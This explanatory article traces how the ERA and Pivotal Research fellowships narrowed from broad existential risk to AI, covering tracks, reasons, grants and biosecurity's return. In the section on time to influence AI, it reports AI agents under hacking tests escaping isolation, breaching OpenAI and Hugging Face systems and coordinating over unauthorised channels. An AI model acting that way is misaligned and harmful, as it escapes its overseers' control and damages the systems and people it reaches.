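# How two existential risk fellowships narrowed towards AI: ERA in Cambridge and CHERI, now Pivotal Research

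## What the two fellowships were and how their scope changed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. People who study such risks usually mean nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers worldwide disasters, whether or not they threaten extinction.

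Since 2021, two European programmes have paid people early in their careers to spend a couple of months researching existential risks. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started one, which a separate organisation, ERA, now runs. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) started the other. CHERI has since become Pivotal Research and holds its fellowship in London. Both programmes at first covered many kinds of risk, but the main fellowship of each now centres on AI.

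### What a fellow does

A fellow receives a stipend and spends eight to ten weeks on a single research project, normally in person, with help from a mentor and a research manager. The mentor is an outside expert in the fellow's subject, who at ERA gives feedback in a weekly call of about an hour. The research manager is on the programme's staff and makes sure the project progresses. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the research manager also makes the final choice of mentor.

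In 2022 CERI paid £5,600 for ten weeks, on top of free rooms in a Cambridge college, food and travel. The programme's founder, Nandini Shiralkar, outlined the 2023 calendar in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023): an abstract at the end of the first week, a presentation in the fifth, and a symposium and final paper in the eighth.

Both programmes have at times divided their places into tracks, each devoted to one risk or field, with its own applicants and research manager. When ERA recruited for 2023, Rethink Priorities' *The Existential Risk Alliance is hiring multiple Cause Area Leads* (2023) advertised pay of £25 an hour for about ten hours a week before the summer. Each lead would judge the applications in one field, find mentors and help fellows settle on a project. A track therefore needed little more than one part-time specialist with good contacts, which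 presumably made it cheap to open and fairly easy to close.

The fellowships exist mainly to launch careers, though the organisers have not always put it that way. In its 2022 call, CERI described a very successful project as one that slightly lowered the chance of catastrophe, and made learning "a secondary goal". After that summer, Aldred (2022) reversed the order in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*, explaining that CERI expected to achieve its goal more by training researchers than through what they wrote in ten weeks. Aldred hoped for "counterfactually more impactful careers", meaning careers with more impact than they would have had without the programme.

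Aldred's version seems more realistic, given that over 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates. Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* likewise says that publication was not the main aim for the 2023 cohort. Pivotal has since put more weight on the research itself. Its mid-2025 call centred the fellowship on "high-quality research output", most often a paper.

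### Cambridge: from CERI to ERA

Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded CERI in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge, and the fellowship has run every year since. The 2022 round had 24 places, by one commenter's count, and five tracks: AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk, extreme climate change, and "miscellaneous and meta". The climate track aimed to develop a field of research on climate change as an existential and global catastrophic risk, according to CERI's *Climate Change Overview*.

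Of the nineteen closing talks Aldred lists, six came under AI, four each under biosecurity and nuclear risk, three under miscellaneous and meta, and two under climate. One pair of fellows worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop anyone using them to build a pathogen. Others studied the danger of nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or the governance of space. AI was already the largest track, and fellows in other tracks also worked on it. A nuclear fellow examined machine learning in nuclear command, and a fellow in the miscellaneous track looked at conflict between AI systems. Still, more than half of the talks had no obvious connection to AI.

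In *Announcing ERA*, nandini (2022) wrote in December 2022 that the fellowship would leave CERI for a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance, and that CERI would go back to being a student group. The name changed because Shiralkar was tired of explaining the differences between CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, and because she wanted the freedom to run a similar programme in another city. The scope did not change. The mission was still to reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe, and the new project looked for leads in the same five fields.

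ERA's 2023 fellowship had 31 fellows and ran from 3 July to 25 August, shortened from ten weeks to eight. The staff list that summer had six research posts: AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change, and miscellaneous and meta. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. Technical AI safety is research on the systems themselves, such as ways to inspect them or keep them under human control. AI had two managers and every other risk had one, although the community manager helped with biosecurity. Several staff, including the managers for AI governance, biosecurity and climate, had been fellows the year before.

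ERA then dropped all its other tracks at once. Its call for summer 2024 invited applications only on AI safety and governance. A note at the end listed what earlier rounds had covered (biosecurity, climate change, nuclear warfare, AI safety and "meta topics") and referred anyone with a different interest to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago. When former staff questioned the choice, an organiser defended it by citing Cambridge's strength in AI and what ERA's AI alumni had gone on to do.

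At least one of the closed tracks had been growing. A former research manager for climate change counted seven climate fellows in all, five of them in 2023. Two gave talks in 2022, so the track grew from two fellows to five in its last year.

That May, ERA wrote on its website that it was focusing on AI "this year", which may have made the change look temporary. The other tracks did not return to the main fellowship, and by 2025 ERA had rewritten its mission as reducing "the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI". This mission covers only risks from AI, but it includes catastrophes that are not existential. The 2024 call had already described the organisation as "formerly" the Existential Risks Alliance.

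The 2025 round also added a third AI field, technical AI governance, which covers technical work that makes rules on AI workable, such as audits and verification. For example, a regulator who wants to limit very large training runs needs a way to learn how much computing power a company has used, and ERA counts such problems in this field. ERA's *Join the Team*, a hiring document from September 2025, lists the same three areas for 2026, when the fellowship ran twice. For the summer round, from 6 July to 11 September, ERA again took applications in the three AI tracks, with biosecurity in a separate fellowship.

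The latest call, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026), offers £10,000 for a ten-week fellowship in AI governance, technical AI governance or technical AI safety, from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Fellows now find their own housing. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows, about as many as the 31 in 2023, so the places that once went to nuclear, climate and biosecurity researchers have in effect gone to AI researchers.

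### Switzerland and London: from CHERI to Pivotal Research

CHERI grew out of Effective Altruism Switzerland, the national branch of a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Its first summer, in 2021, was modest. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant list lists Naomi Nederlof, later CHERI's director, as running a six-week programme on global catastrophic risks for students in Switzerland. That summer CHERI also agreed to take four students referred by other summer programmes that had run out of room (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021).

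A joint survey of fellows from CHERI, CERI and a Stanford programme shows that CHERI ran a summer programme in 2022, and Pivotal's later numbering of its cohorts is consistent with this. Neither establishes which risks the fellows could choose.

In 2023 CHERI ran an eight-week fellowship in Geneva, from 3 July to 27 August, on global catastrophic risks in general. It was "particularly eager" for people interested in governance because it had close connections with policy organisations, but it also welcomed technical questions. CHERI did not list specific risks in its call for applications or state a preference for AI, so a project on nuclear weapons or climate would seem to have been eligible.

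In spring 2024 Pivotal Research announced its new name, a new home for the fellowship and new leadership in one post. It said it had changed its name because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. Nederlof became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, formerly CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety research at ERA the summer before, became co-directors. The fellowship moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, because the Swiss network of people working on catastrophic risk was small, but the organisation as a whole did not move.

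The fellowship still covered more than AI after CHERI was renamed Pivotal Research. The 2024 fellowship, which ran for nine weeks from 1 July to 30 August, accepted work on technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* page, which Häberli edited that April, also names advanced AI and biotechnology. A commenter on ERA's call that spring suggested CHERI to people with non-AI projects.

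That advice was only partly sound. Pivotal had limited the fellowship to "emerging technologies", which fits engineered pathogens but hardly fits nuclear weapons or climate change. So the fellowship did narrow in 2024, from catastrophic risks in general to AI and biology. Pivotal announced the narrower scope and its new name together, but the scope was not the reason for the new name.

For its February to April 2025 round, Pivotal Research again invited applicants in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. The next call, *Applications Open* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025), replaced biosecurity with "AI-Bio" and added technical AI governance. AI-Bio, which Pivotal now writes as AIxBio, is work on how advances in AI change biological risks and the defences against them. In 2022 a CERI fellow presented a project on spotting outbreaks sooner in West Africa. A similar project would have suited the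 old biosecurity track but would probably need an AI component to get into the new one.

The same call changed how Pivotal chose fellows. Until then, applicants had submitted a proposal and Pivotal had found them a mentor. From mid-2025 they applied to particular mentors, each with their own research direction, although they could still ask Pivotal to match them. The list of mentors now largely determines which subjects fellows can pursue, as the list of tracks used to, because a subject that no mentor offers is hard to pursue even if the call allows it.

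Harvard's careers service described the programme's round of 9 February to 10 April 2026 as being about the "safety and governance of frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable systems of the day. The description is fair but omits AIxBio, which Pivotal Research's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* still lists beside technical safety, governance and technical governance. Two mentors from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered a project on testing AI systems for biological risk.

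The next call, for a fellowship running from 29 June to 28 August 2026, lists no tracks. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) ask for people who are serious about "AI going well" and again name SecureBio among the mentors' employers. They expected a cohort of about 25 and counted 129 alumni from the previous seven cohorts.

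### The accepted risks, year by year

ERA covered five fields in 2023 and only AI in 2024. Pivotal narrowed more gradually, first in 2024 and again in mid-2025. The table covers only the main fellowships and leaves out the separate biosecurity fellowships that both organisations have also opened. "Unconfirmed" means that no announcement confirms which risks a round covered.

| Year | CERI, then ERA | CHERI, then Pivotal Research |
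|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Existential risks; tracks unconfirmed | Global catastrophic risks; list unconfirmed |
| 2022 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, extreme climate change, miscellaneous and meta | Unconfirmed, though a programme ran |
| 2023 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate change, miscellaneous and meta | Global catastrophic risks in general, with a preference for governance; no list of risks |
| 2024 | AI safety and governance | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
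| 2025 | Technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance | February to April: AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity. June to August: technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, technical AI governance, AI-Bio |
| 2026 | The same three AI tracks | February to April: technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, AIxBio. June to August: AI; tracks unconfirmed |
| 2027 | January to March: the same three AI tracks | Unconfirmed |

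The table shows which fields each programme was willing to accept, not whom it selected. Pivotal's 2024 cohort had 15 fellows: seven in AI governance, six in technical AI safety and two in biosecurity. Pivotal's calls for applications were clearly broader than ERA's that summer, but the cohorts differed in scope only by the two biosecurity fellows.

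## Why the organisers chose to concentrate on AI

ERA first explained its choice publicly in a single sentence, in the note at the end of its 2024 call, saying that it wanted to put its effort into "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Elsewhere in the call, it told applicants that AI systems were becoming more autonomous and that this brought a greater responsibility to develop them safely. It also repeated a list of four dangers from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: malicious use, a race to build AI, failures inside the organisations that develop it, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control.

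None of this was new in 2024. Moritz, who had managed ERA's research on AI governance and had briefly been its associate director, soon asked in the comments why ERA was giving AI priority over everything else that year. Moritz pointed out that AI was already an increasingly capable emerging technology in 2023, when ERA ran tracks on other risks too. An organiser's long reply is the fullest account ERA has given of the decision.

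The organiser put the decision down largely to ERA's track record and its "comparative advantage", meaning the work it was best placed to do. The organiser also said that the focus on AI "does not diminish the importance" of research on other risks. This makes ERA's position easier to defend, because it only had to show that a place on its fellowship would do more good if it went to someone working on AI, not that AI was more dangerous than nuclear war or pandemics.

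### Cambridge's AI centres

A fellowship needs mentors and research managers who know the subject, and it helps if fellows can meet other people in the field. Cambridge offered all of this for AI. ERA was working with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university institute that studies AI and its effects, and with the Krueger AI Safety Lab in the engineering department. It also had links with AI researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Meridian Office, where ERA was based, also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent AI safety projects. The organiser called this an "ideal ecosystem" for finding mentors and research managers. If ERA could supervise AI fellows better than fellows in other subjects, it made sense to take more of them.

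Moritz was unconvinced, because the AI centres had been there for years and, as far as Moritz knew, CERI and ERA had always worked from the Meridian Office. Moritz wondered whether ERA had only just noticed the advantage. This is a fair question about timing, but it does little to weaken the argument, because an organisation can be slow to use a real advantage.

Moritz's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that CSER is also nearby and studies the whole range of existential risks. If having a good partner nearby is a reason to work on that partner's subject, ERA also had a reason to stay broad.

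The former research manager for climate change went further, arguing that Cambridge stood out for its history of collaboration between people working on different risks, especially through CSER. London might have been a better location for AI governance, since it probably had one of the largest concentrations of people in that field. On this view, ERA's focus on AI gave up a particular strength of Cambridge for work that could be done at least as well in London.

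But ERA already had an office and university partners in Cambridge, so the useful comparison was between AI and the other fields it could support there, not between cities. The organiser did not really make that comparison. In the reply, the organiser listed Cambridge's strengths in AI but did not mention how hard it was to find good mentors for biosecurity, nuclear or climate fellows.

Mentors also don't need to live nearby. When CHERI became Pivotal and moved its fellowship to London, Pivotal Research (2024) said that mentor access was not "a huge concern" because it expected most meetings between fellows and mentors to be virtual. ERA's mentors normally give feedback in a weekly call. Local expertise probably matters more for hiring research managers and for who fellows meet day to day. Having that expertise nearby was a good reason for ERA to have a strong AI track, but a fairly weak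 reason to close all the others.

### Openings for newcomers

Most of those who discussed the argument from jobs think it is the better one, and it follows from what ERA thought the fellowship was for. In 2023, ERA published a theory of change, a written account of how its activities were meant to lead to its goal. ERA aimed to increase the number of people doing research on existential risk by recruiting promising candidates, training them, introducing them to experts and letting them find out whether the work suited them.

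ERA also rated its confidence in each of the assumptions behind this plan. It was highly confident that there was demand for the fellowship and that fellows would be willing to learn. Its confidence was "low" for only one assumption, that fellows would stay in existential risk research afterwards. Some fellows came to test whether they were suited to the field, and ERA expected some of them to decide against it.

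A shortage of jobs makes this problem worse. A fellow who spends the summer on nuclear risk and turns out to be good at it still needs an employer willing to hire someone with little experience. Without one, the field may lose a researcher the programme has trained. If AI organisations hire more junior people, a place in the AI track is more likely to lead to a career.

The organiser argued that AI gave early-career researchers a "unique opportunity" to make a significant impact, which seemed harder in "well-established fields like nuclear or climate change". The organiser's evidence was the record of ERA's AI alumni, which former staff disputed. The organiser did not say why an established field should be harder to enter. One plausible explanation is that older fields expect a doctorate or years of experience, whereas many AI safety organisations are new and have fewer fixed requirements.

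The former climate research manager was sceptical of ERA's other reasons but largely accepted that AI had more roles for talented junior people that were clearly about existential risk. Many people work on climate change, but presumably few are paid to study whether it could cause a global catastrophe. The manager thought that this argument on balance supported the switch, but doubted that it settled the question of counterfactual impact, since some AI fellows might have found the same jobs without ERA. Moritz also thought that AI had probably gained many more openings than nuclear or climate work over the previous year, though many new people were competing for them.

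That competition continues. In its spring 2026 call, Pivotal Research (2026) put its own acceptance rate at around 3% and the rate at similar programmes at between 1% and 5%. With about 25 places, 3% would mean roughly 800 applications. These figures don't measure how hard it is to start a career in AI safety, because fellowships are not jobs and one person may apply to several. They do suggest that more openings need not improve each newcomer's odds.

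ERA's argument also leaves out biosecurity, which it dropped at the same time as nuclear risk and climate change. The organiser said those two fields were harder to enter but did not mention biosecurity, which may have had the same shortage of junior roles.

### A limited time to influence AI

In the same reply, the organiser wrote of a "timely opportunity" to influence AI's development, both technically and through policy. The reasoning is roughly that companies and governments are now making choices about how to build and regulate AI, and some of those choices will be hard to reverse. A researcher who enters the field soon may be able to influence decisions that would be too late to change in ten years. Work on nuclear weapons probably depends less on when someone starts, although an arms control negotiation or a crisis can make it urgent too.

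Moritz sympathised with this part, having changed focus "somewhat radically" over the previous twelve months in order to contribute to AI safety.

ERA did not say in 2024 how long the opportunity would last, but in August 2026 Reuben wrote in the call for the 2027 fellowship that the next two to three years "could be critical for mitigating frontier-AI risks". The call also described an incident from that July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities internally with some of the usual safeguards reduced. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They worked together as a "swarm", communicated through unauthorised channels and took actions that no human had directly instructed.

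In ERA's 2024 call, rogue AI was one item on a list of possible dangers. Two years later, ERA could point to agents that had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, which makes the incident less representative of ordinary use, but it is much stronger evidence than ERA had when it closed the other tracks. It supports the claim that AI has become dangerous quickly, but is weaker evidence about how much time remains to influence what happens next. People could reasonably dispute the estimate of two to three years.

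If the estimate is right, it is also a problem for a programme that trains beginners. The winter fellowship ends on 26 March 2027. Counted from the publication of the call, the critical period would end between August 2028 and August 2029, so a fellow would have about 17 to 29 months to find a position and do something useful in it. Someone finishing a PhD might manage this, but a second-year undergraduate probably would not. ERA may have taken this into account. In 2024 it expected the fellowship to be most useful to people early in their careers and to students, "from undergraduates to postgraduates". For 2027 it invites "researchers and entrepreneurs, including PhD students", although it still encourages people to apply if they are unsure whether they qualify.

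### Pivotal's reasons

Pivotal has explained its change of name and location more fully than its choice of subjects. It changed its name to reflect its work outside Switzerland, and it moved the fellowship mainly because the Swiss network was small.

A commenter on the announcement said that fellows would meet more people in London, but that the programme would be less distinct from ERA and MATS, another research programme, and that mainland Europe, which had fewer fellowships, would lose one. Pivotal Research largely agreed but still preferred London because it wanted to immerse fellows in a "rich intellectual environment". It thought its new shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI, was especially good for this. It had also learned from running fellowships elsewhere that they are a poor way to build a new research community, since they last only part of the year and most people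 then leave.

This argument is more persuasive than ERA's about Cambridge, because Pivotal was choosing between places and had tried the alternative. But it is an argument for London, and it would apply equally to biosecurity and AI fellows if London had a good community in both fields.

The choice of office may nevertheless have made AI the natural focus of the programme. In late 2024, while still accepting biosecurity applicants, Pivotal Research (2024) advertised the chance to build a network within "the AI safety research community in London and beyond". That network would be more useful to someone in AI safety than to someone who studies pandemics. Pivotal did not give this as a reason for narrowing the fellowship, so the connection is only a guess.

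In 2024 Pivotal focused on "emerging technologies", the same phrase ERA used to justify an AI-only programme, though Pivotal took it to include biotechnology. Pivotal gave no argument for leaving out older dangers such as nuclear weapons.

Pivotal has also given no public reason for dropping general biosecurity from its main fellowship in mid-2025. *Applications Open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (Pivotal Research, 2025) explains that applicants would now choose a mentor first so that experienced researchers could define good projects from the start. It lists "AI-Bio" where the previous call had biosecurity, but doesn't explain the change. When Pivotal launched a separate biodefence fellowship in 2026, it described itself as "best known for our AI safety fellowships" and as "branching into" the new area, again without explaining the earlier change.

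Pivotal may have concentrated on AI partly because few of its fellows worked on biosecurity, only two of the fifteen in 2024. It may also have had trouble finding biosecurity mentors, or have thought that the overlap with AI was the most urgent part of the field. It probably still considered biological risk important, since by 2026 it was calling it one of the most pressing sources of existential risk.

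Pivotal made its most direct case for AI in its spring 2026 call, where it argued that AI "may be the most consequential technology humanity builds" and that whether it goes well depends largely on how many talented people work on it seriously. But Pivotal published the call about a year after it dropped general biosecurity, so this argument may not be the reason for that decision.

### What the funder paid for

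Both programmes received grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. The stated purpose of its grants to the Cambridge programme changed in 2024. The March 2022 grant was for students researching existential risk reduction, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, and Open Philanthropy gave much the same purpose for its January 2023 grant to ERA. In 2024, it instead described ERA's fellowship as one that "focuses on reducing risks from advanced AI". The grant in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* was more than twice as large, and paid for two fellowships with this focus and a conference on technical AI governance.

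The purpose of the grants to CHERI and Pivotal remained broader than AI. Open Philanthropy supported research on "global catastrophic risks" in 2023 and reported doing so again in 2024. In *Pivotal Research*, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives the same purpose for another grant in November 2024.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
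| March 2022 | CERI | $509,543 | Existential risks |
| January 2023 | ERA | £661,720, originally £815,760 | Existential risks |
| May 2023 | CHERI | $286,500, in two grants | Global catastrophic risks |
| 2024 | ERA | £809,000, perhaps reduced later | Risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | Pivotal | CHF 354,860 | Global catastrophic risks |
| November 2024 | Pivotal | £686,000, originally £663,000 | Global catastrophic risks |
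| 2025 | ERA | £1,876,458 | Risks from advanced AI |

The size of ERA's 2024 grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* converts £809,000 to $1,015,101, but Open Philanthropy converts the same sum to $832,814. The second figure implies a rate of about $1.03 to the pound, while the other sterling grants in the table imply $1.24 to $1.26. Open Philanthropy most likely reduced the grant to around £664,000 and updated only the dollar figure. It had cut the 2023 grant by a similar amount, from the £815,760 it first announced.

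Sources also disagree on the date of the funding. Good Ventures gives January 2024, while Open Philanthropy later referred to its "April 2024 support". If January is correct, ERA had probably settled on an AI programme well before applications closed on 5 April. Even then, we would not know whether ERA proposed the change and found a willing funder, or already knew what the funder preferred. The organiser's reply to Moritz does not mention funding.

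Pivotal's grants are some evidence that Open Philanthropy did not require the fellowships it funded to cover only AI. It supported Pivotal in 2024, when the programme openly accepted biosecurity researchers. The November grant probably helped pay for the 2025 rounds, and its stated purpose would have allowed Pivotal to keep general biosecurity. Open Philanthropy may still have informally preferred AI, but the grant descriptions give no sign that it asked either organisation to narrow its scope.

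## The case for keeping other risks in the programme

The best evidence that ERA gave something up in 2024 comes from a review by two of its own staff, Gideon Futerman and Nandini Shiralkar, of the talks, workshops and reading groups they had put on for fellows in the summer of 2023. That year's fellowship was ERA's last with five fields.

### What fellows learned from one another

ERA ran 34 events with outside speakers in eight weeks. The summer opened with a two-day workshop on existential risk as a whole, taught mainly by researchers from CSER, and the speakers openly disagreed with each other. Fellows could also join discussion groups on AI and nuclear risk, and an existing group on biological risk. Almost every event drew people from several tracks. ERA had decided before the summer that the events should be "intentionally broad", so that fellows would leave with a better grasp of the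 whole subject as well as their own project.

Fellows seem to have liked the result. On average they rated their satisfaction with the knowledge they had gained at 8.4 out of 10, the events at 7.7 and their gain in research skills at 7.1. Futerman and Shiralkar thought the events had taught fellows more about existential risk in general than about their own fields.

The lower score for research skills suggests a drawback of mixing different risks in one programme. ERA tried to teach research methods but said it did so "rather unsuccessfully", partly because the projects had so little in common. One fellow might be working on the theory of AI agents and another on treaties about very unlikely disasters. The events were also less useful to people with narrow projects than to people with broad ones. Methods should be somewhat easier to teach in an AI-only programme, though technical safety and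 governance still need quite different ones.

These ratings can't show whether a mixed cohort learns more than a specialised one. Staff wrote the review from their own fellows' answers and had no single-risk cohort for comparison. Many fellows named contact with other fellows as the most important part of the summer, but people who live and work together for eight weeks might say that on any programme. The two authors had high confidence that the reading groups got people talking across fields, but only weak confidence that giving every field its own events had helped fellows learn from each other's fields. In the introduction to the series, Shiralkar also warned that ERA's lessons might not apply elsewhere.

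In the comments on ERA's 2024 call, the former research manager for climate change, who had also been a fellow, wrote that many fellows had said it was useful to have people from different fields around. The manager added that most events were not about AI and still attracted people from every track. ERA's list of events is consistent with the claim that most were not about AI, since only about a quarter of the sessions dealt with it.

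This might have helped someone working on AI. Paul Ingram of CSER spoke about forty years of engaging governments on nuclear risk, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former NATO official, spoke about difficult negotiations. A fellow designing an international agreement on AI would have had good reason to attend both talks. An AI-only programme could invite the same speakers, but it could not as easily give fellows a colleague who spends the whole summer on arms control. It might also struggle to find the speakers. ERA said that strong networks in several fields had made it easier to approach a varied group of speakers, and research managers in those fields presumably brought some of the contacts.

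### Breadth as part of the purpose

ERA's 2023 theory of change put fellows' understanding of existential risk first among its objectives, ahead of their research skills. It described the opening workshop as a way to show fellows early on that ERA welcomed different views of the subject. On this account, the fellowship was meant to teach a broad view of existential risk as well as research skills.

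But ERA had not permanently committed itself to breadth. Its main uncertainties included whether the fellowship should lean towards generalist or specialist training, and what kind of specialist training even made sense for existential risk. ERA settled the question in practice with its 2024 call, without referring to it.

In a second comment on the call, Moritz, who had written the theory of change with Shiralkar and Tilman Räuker, found "something interesting" in the shift to AI by an organisation formerly called the Existential Risk Alliance. Moritz asked whether a new theory of change would come with the new scope, but nobody from ERA replied in the thread. The question was reasonable because the old document explained how ERA would produce more researchers on existential risk. An AI-only programme needs a somewhat different explanation, covering why the field needs more AI specialists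 in particular and how much they should know about anything else.

Some of ERA's staff and speakers were also making a wider argument for breadth at the time. In May 2023, CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on pluralism in the study of existential risk. That August, in the last two weeks of ERA's fellowship, eighteen of those who had attended signed a declaration in its favour. Futerman (2023), in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, gave four reasons for wanting a community with many methods, assumptions and values:

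- Evidence about unprecedented disasters is so sparse that no single approach has a decisive case, so it is prudent to pursue several.
- Disagreement can lead people to ideas that none of them would have reached alone.
- Reducing these risks is largely a political task, and a varied community can build broader coalitions.
- People are uncertain about ethics, and their ethical views affect which futures they want to prevent.

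The signatories included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, SJ Beard and Paul Ingram of CSER, and Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's existential risk programme. At least six of the eighteen, Futerman among them, had led sessions for ERA's fellows that summer. This overlap helps to explain why the 2023 programme looked as it did, but it also means the statement is not really independent support for the programme.

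They accepted that pluralism takes time and money, creates more conflict, and makes it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. The last of these matters a lot if ERA is right that there are only a few years left to influence AI.

One commenter disliked the statement because it praised diversity without saying which neglected views deserved another look. Futerman conceded that the vagueness was a weakness, but thought it unavoidable in a text that such different people could all sign.

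I think the bigger difficulty, for anyone who wants to use the statement against ERA, is that it concerns a whole field.

A field can stay varied while some of its programmes specialise. The signatories were also mostly concerned with methods and assumptions, and a cohort working only on AI could differ widely on those. Futerman even doubted that purely technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) gains much from being part of the wider field. In the same discussion, Futerman suggested that Open Philanthropy could have funded fellowships in developing countries instead of ERA's.

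Similar views had support well beyond ERA's circle. In March 2024, less than four weeks before applications to ERA's first AI-only round closed, CSER (2024) said in another statement that people make better decisions when they draw on different perspectives. The statement's 27 supporters included the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Toby Ord and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has also said that it wants a pluralistic field. Neither organisation was writing about fellowships.

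### Where other applicants could go

A more practical worry is that newcomers will have fewer ways to enter small fields. ERA's climate track had only a handful of places, but few programmes would pay a newcomer to study climate change as an existential risk, so losing those places could matter more than losing the same number in AI.

One objection is that a programme may specialise if others cover the remaining risks. ERA seems to have had this in mind when it referred people with other interests to the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which runs a ten-week summer fellowship. In 2024 this was a good match, as XLab (2024) invited work on AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers" such as migration caused by climate change. But XLab stopped taking applications on 22 March, two weeks before ERA did, so anyone who read ERA's call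 after that date had already missed the alternative.

Chicago's fellowship has since narrowed too. According to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* (2026), the 2026 fellowship was for people working on AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the overlap between them. It no longer covered biosecurity or climate change. XLab planned to take 15 to 20 fellows, who needed permission to work in the United States because it could not sponsor visas. ERA had recruited worldwide and helped with visas, so Chicago is no substitute for many of the people ERA used to take.

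Chicago still makes a case for nuclear work. Its call says that hardly anyone knows both AI and nuclear security well, and that nuclear researchers have neglected what happens after a bomb goes off, including nuclear winter and civil defence. But Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy gave the laboratory $244,728, one of two grants totalling $380,800, through a call for work on risks from transformative AI. The same page describes the fellowship as covering "AI and other existential risk areas", so the funder evidently did not insist on AI alone.

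The other suggestion in 2024 was CHERI, which narrowed as well once it had become Pivotal Research.

So the reply was reasonable when ERA closed its tracks, but it is weaker now. Each programme could specialise on the assumption that another would stay broad, and nobody was responsible for checking that one did. A nuclear researcher with the right to work in America can still apply to the Chicago fellowship, but none of the three fellowships now advertises places for people who want to study extreme climate change.

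### The return of biosecurity

Biosecurity has done better. After two summers without a biosecurity track, in 2024 and 2025, ERA announced a full-time, eight-week "AIxBiosecurity" fellowship in autumn 2025. It ran the fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a local group that helps people find work and collaborators in the field. Applications closed on 5 November, according to *AIxBiosecurity Fellowship (Winter 2026)* (2025), and the first fellows came to Cambridge that winter.

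The hub's co-founder, Grace Braithwaite (2026), said the lack of fellowships for people who wanted to learn about biosecurity or try it out was a gap that "kept coming up". This is close to the old argument for keeping the track. Braithwaite also described a weekly biosecurity group that met in Cambridge long before the hub began in November 2023. ERA therefore had at least some local expertise to draw on when it dropped biosecurity, even if it had more in AI.

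A second cohort started on 6 July 2026, this time for ten weeks. *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), a listing by the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, advertised social events with fellows on ERA's AI fellowship, which ran at the same time. This brings back some of the mixing that people valued in 2023, though only between two fields.

Pivotal followed with its Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, scheduled for 3 August to 2 October 2026 at its usual London office. It planned for at least 20 fellows, ten times the number of biosecurity fellows in its 2024 cohort. Applicants did not need a background in biology. Pivotal wanted both researchers and people who could run projects, because much of the work of strengthening defences is not research.

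Braithwaite also mentions two other new routes, a biosecurity stream at the part-time research programme SPAR and a fellowship at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Someone hoping to enter the field in 2026 probably had more choice than in 2023, when ERA still had a biosecurity track.

### Pivotal's argument for biodefence

Pivotal published a long explanation of why it was opening the fellowship, drawing heavily on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving. It distinguishes biodefence from biosecurity in general, which often emphasises prevention. Biodefence covers the systems that protect people once prevention has failed, such as detection and protective equipment.

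Pivotal argues that the gravest biological risks are engineered. Natural diseases do not evolve to kill everyone, and humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Pivotal cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie that engineered threats make up more than 99% of biological existential risk. It also argues that AI is increasing this risk by giving dangerous capabilities to people who used to lack them.

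The survival argument is good evidence about extinction but much weaker evidence about smaller catastrophes. A natural pandemic could kill many millions of people without threatening the species. ERA's biosecurity fellowship is broader in this respect because it covers natural as well as engineered threats.

Pivotal next argues that prevention is too fragile to rely on. An attacker may only need to get past an AI model's safeguards once, and large-scale defences take months or years to build. Pivotal therefore wants "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that are already in place when prevention fails. It thinks this is achievable because good general defences work against many threats, so nobody has to predict which one will occur.

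Pivotal also thinks very few people are doing the work. It quotes an estimate by Chris Bakerlee that about 160 people work full-time on existential biological risk, and suggests that fewer than 30 of them may work on defence in depth. If so, a cohort of 20 would equal an eighth of the field and more than two-thirds of the smaller group. This is probably the strongest argument for a fellowship, although fellows stay for nine weeks and some will leave the field afterwards.

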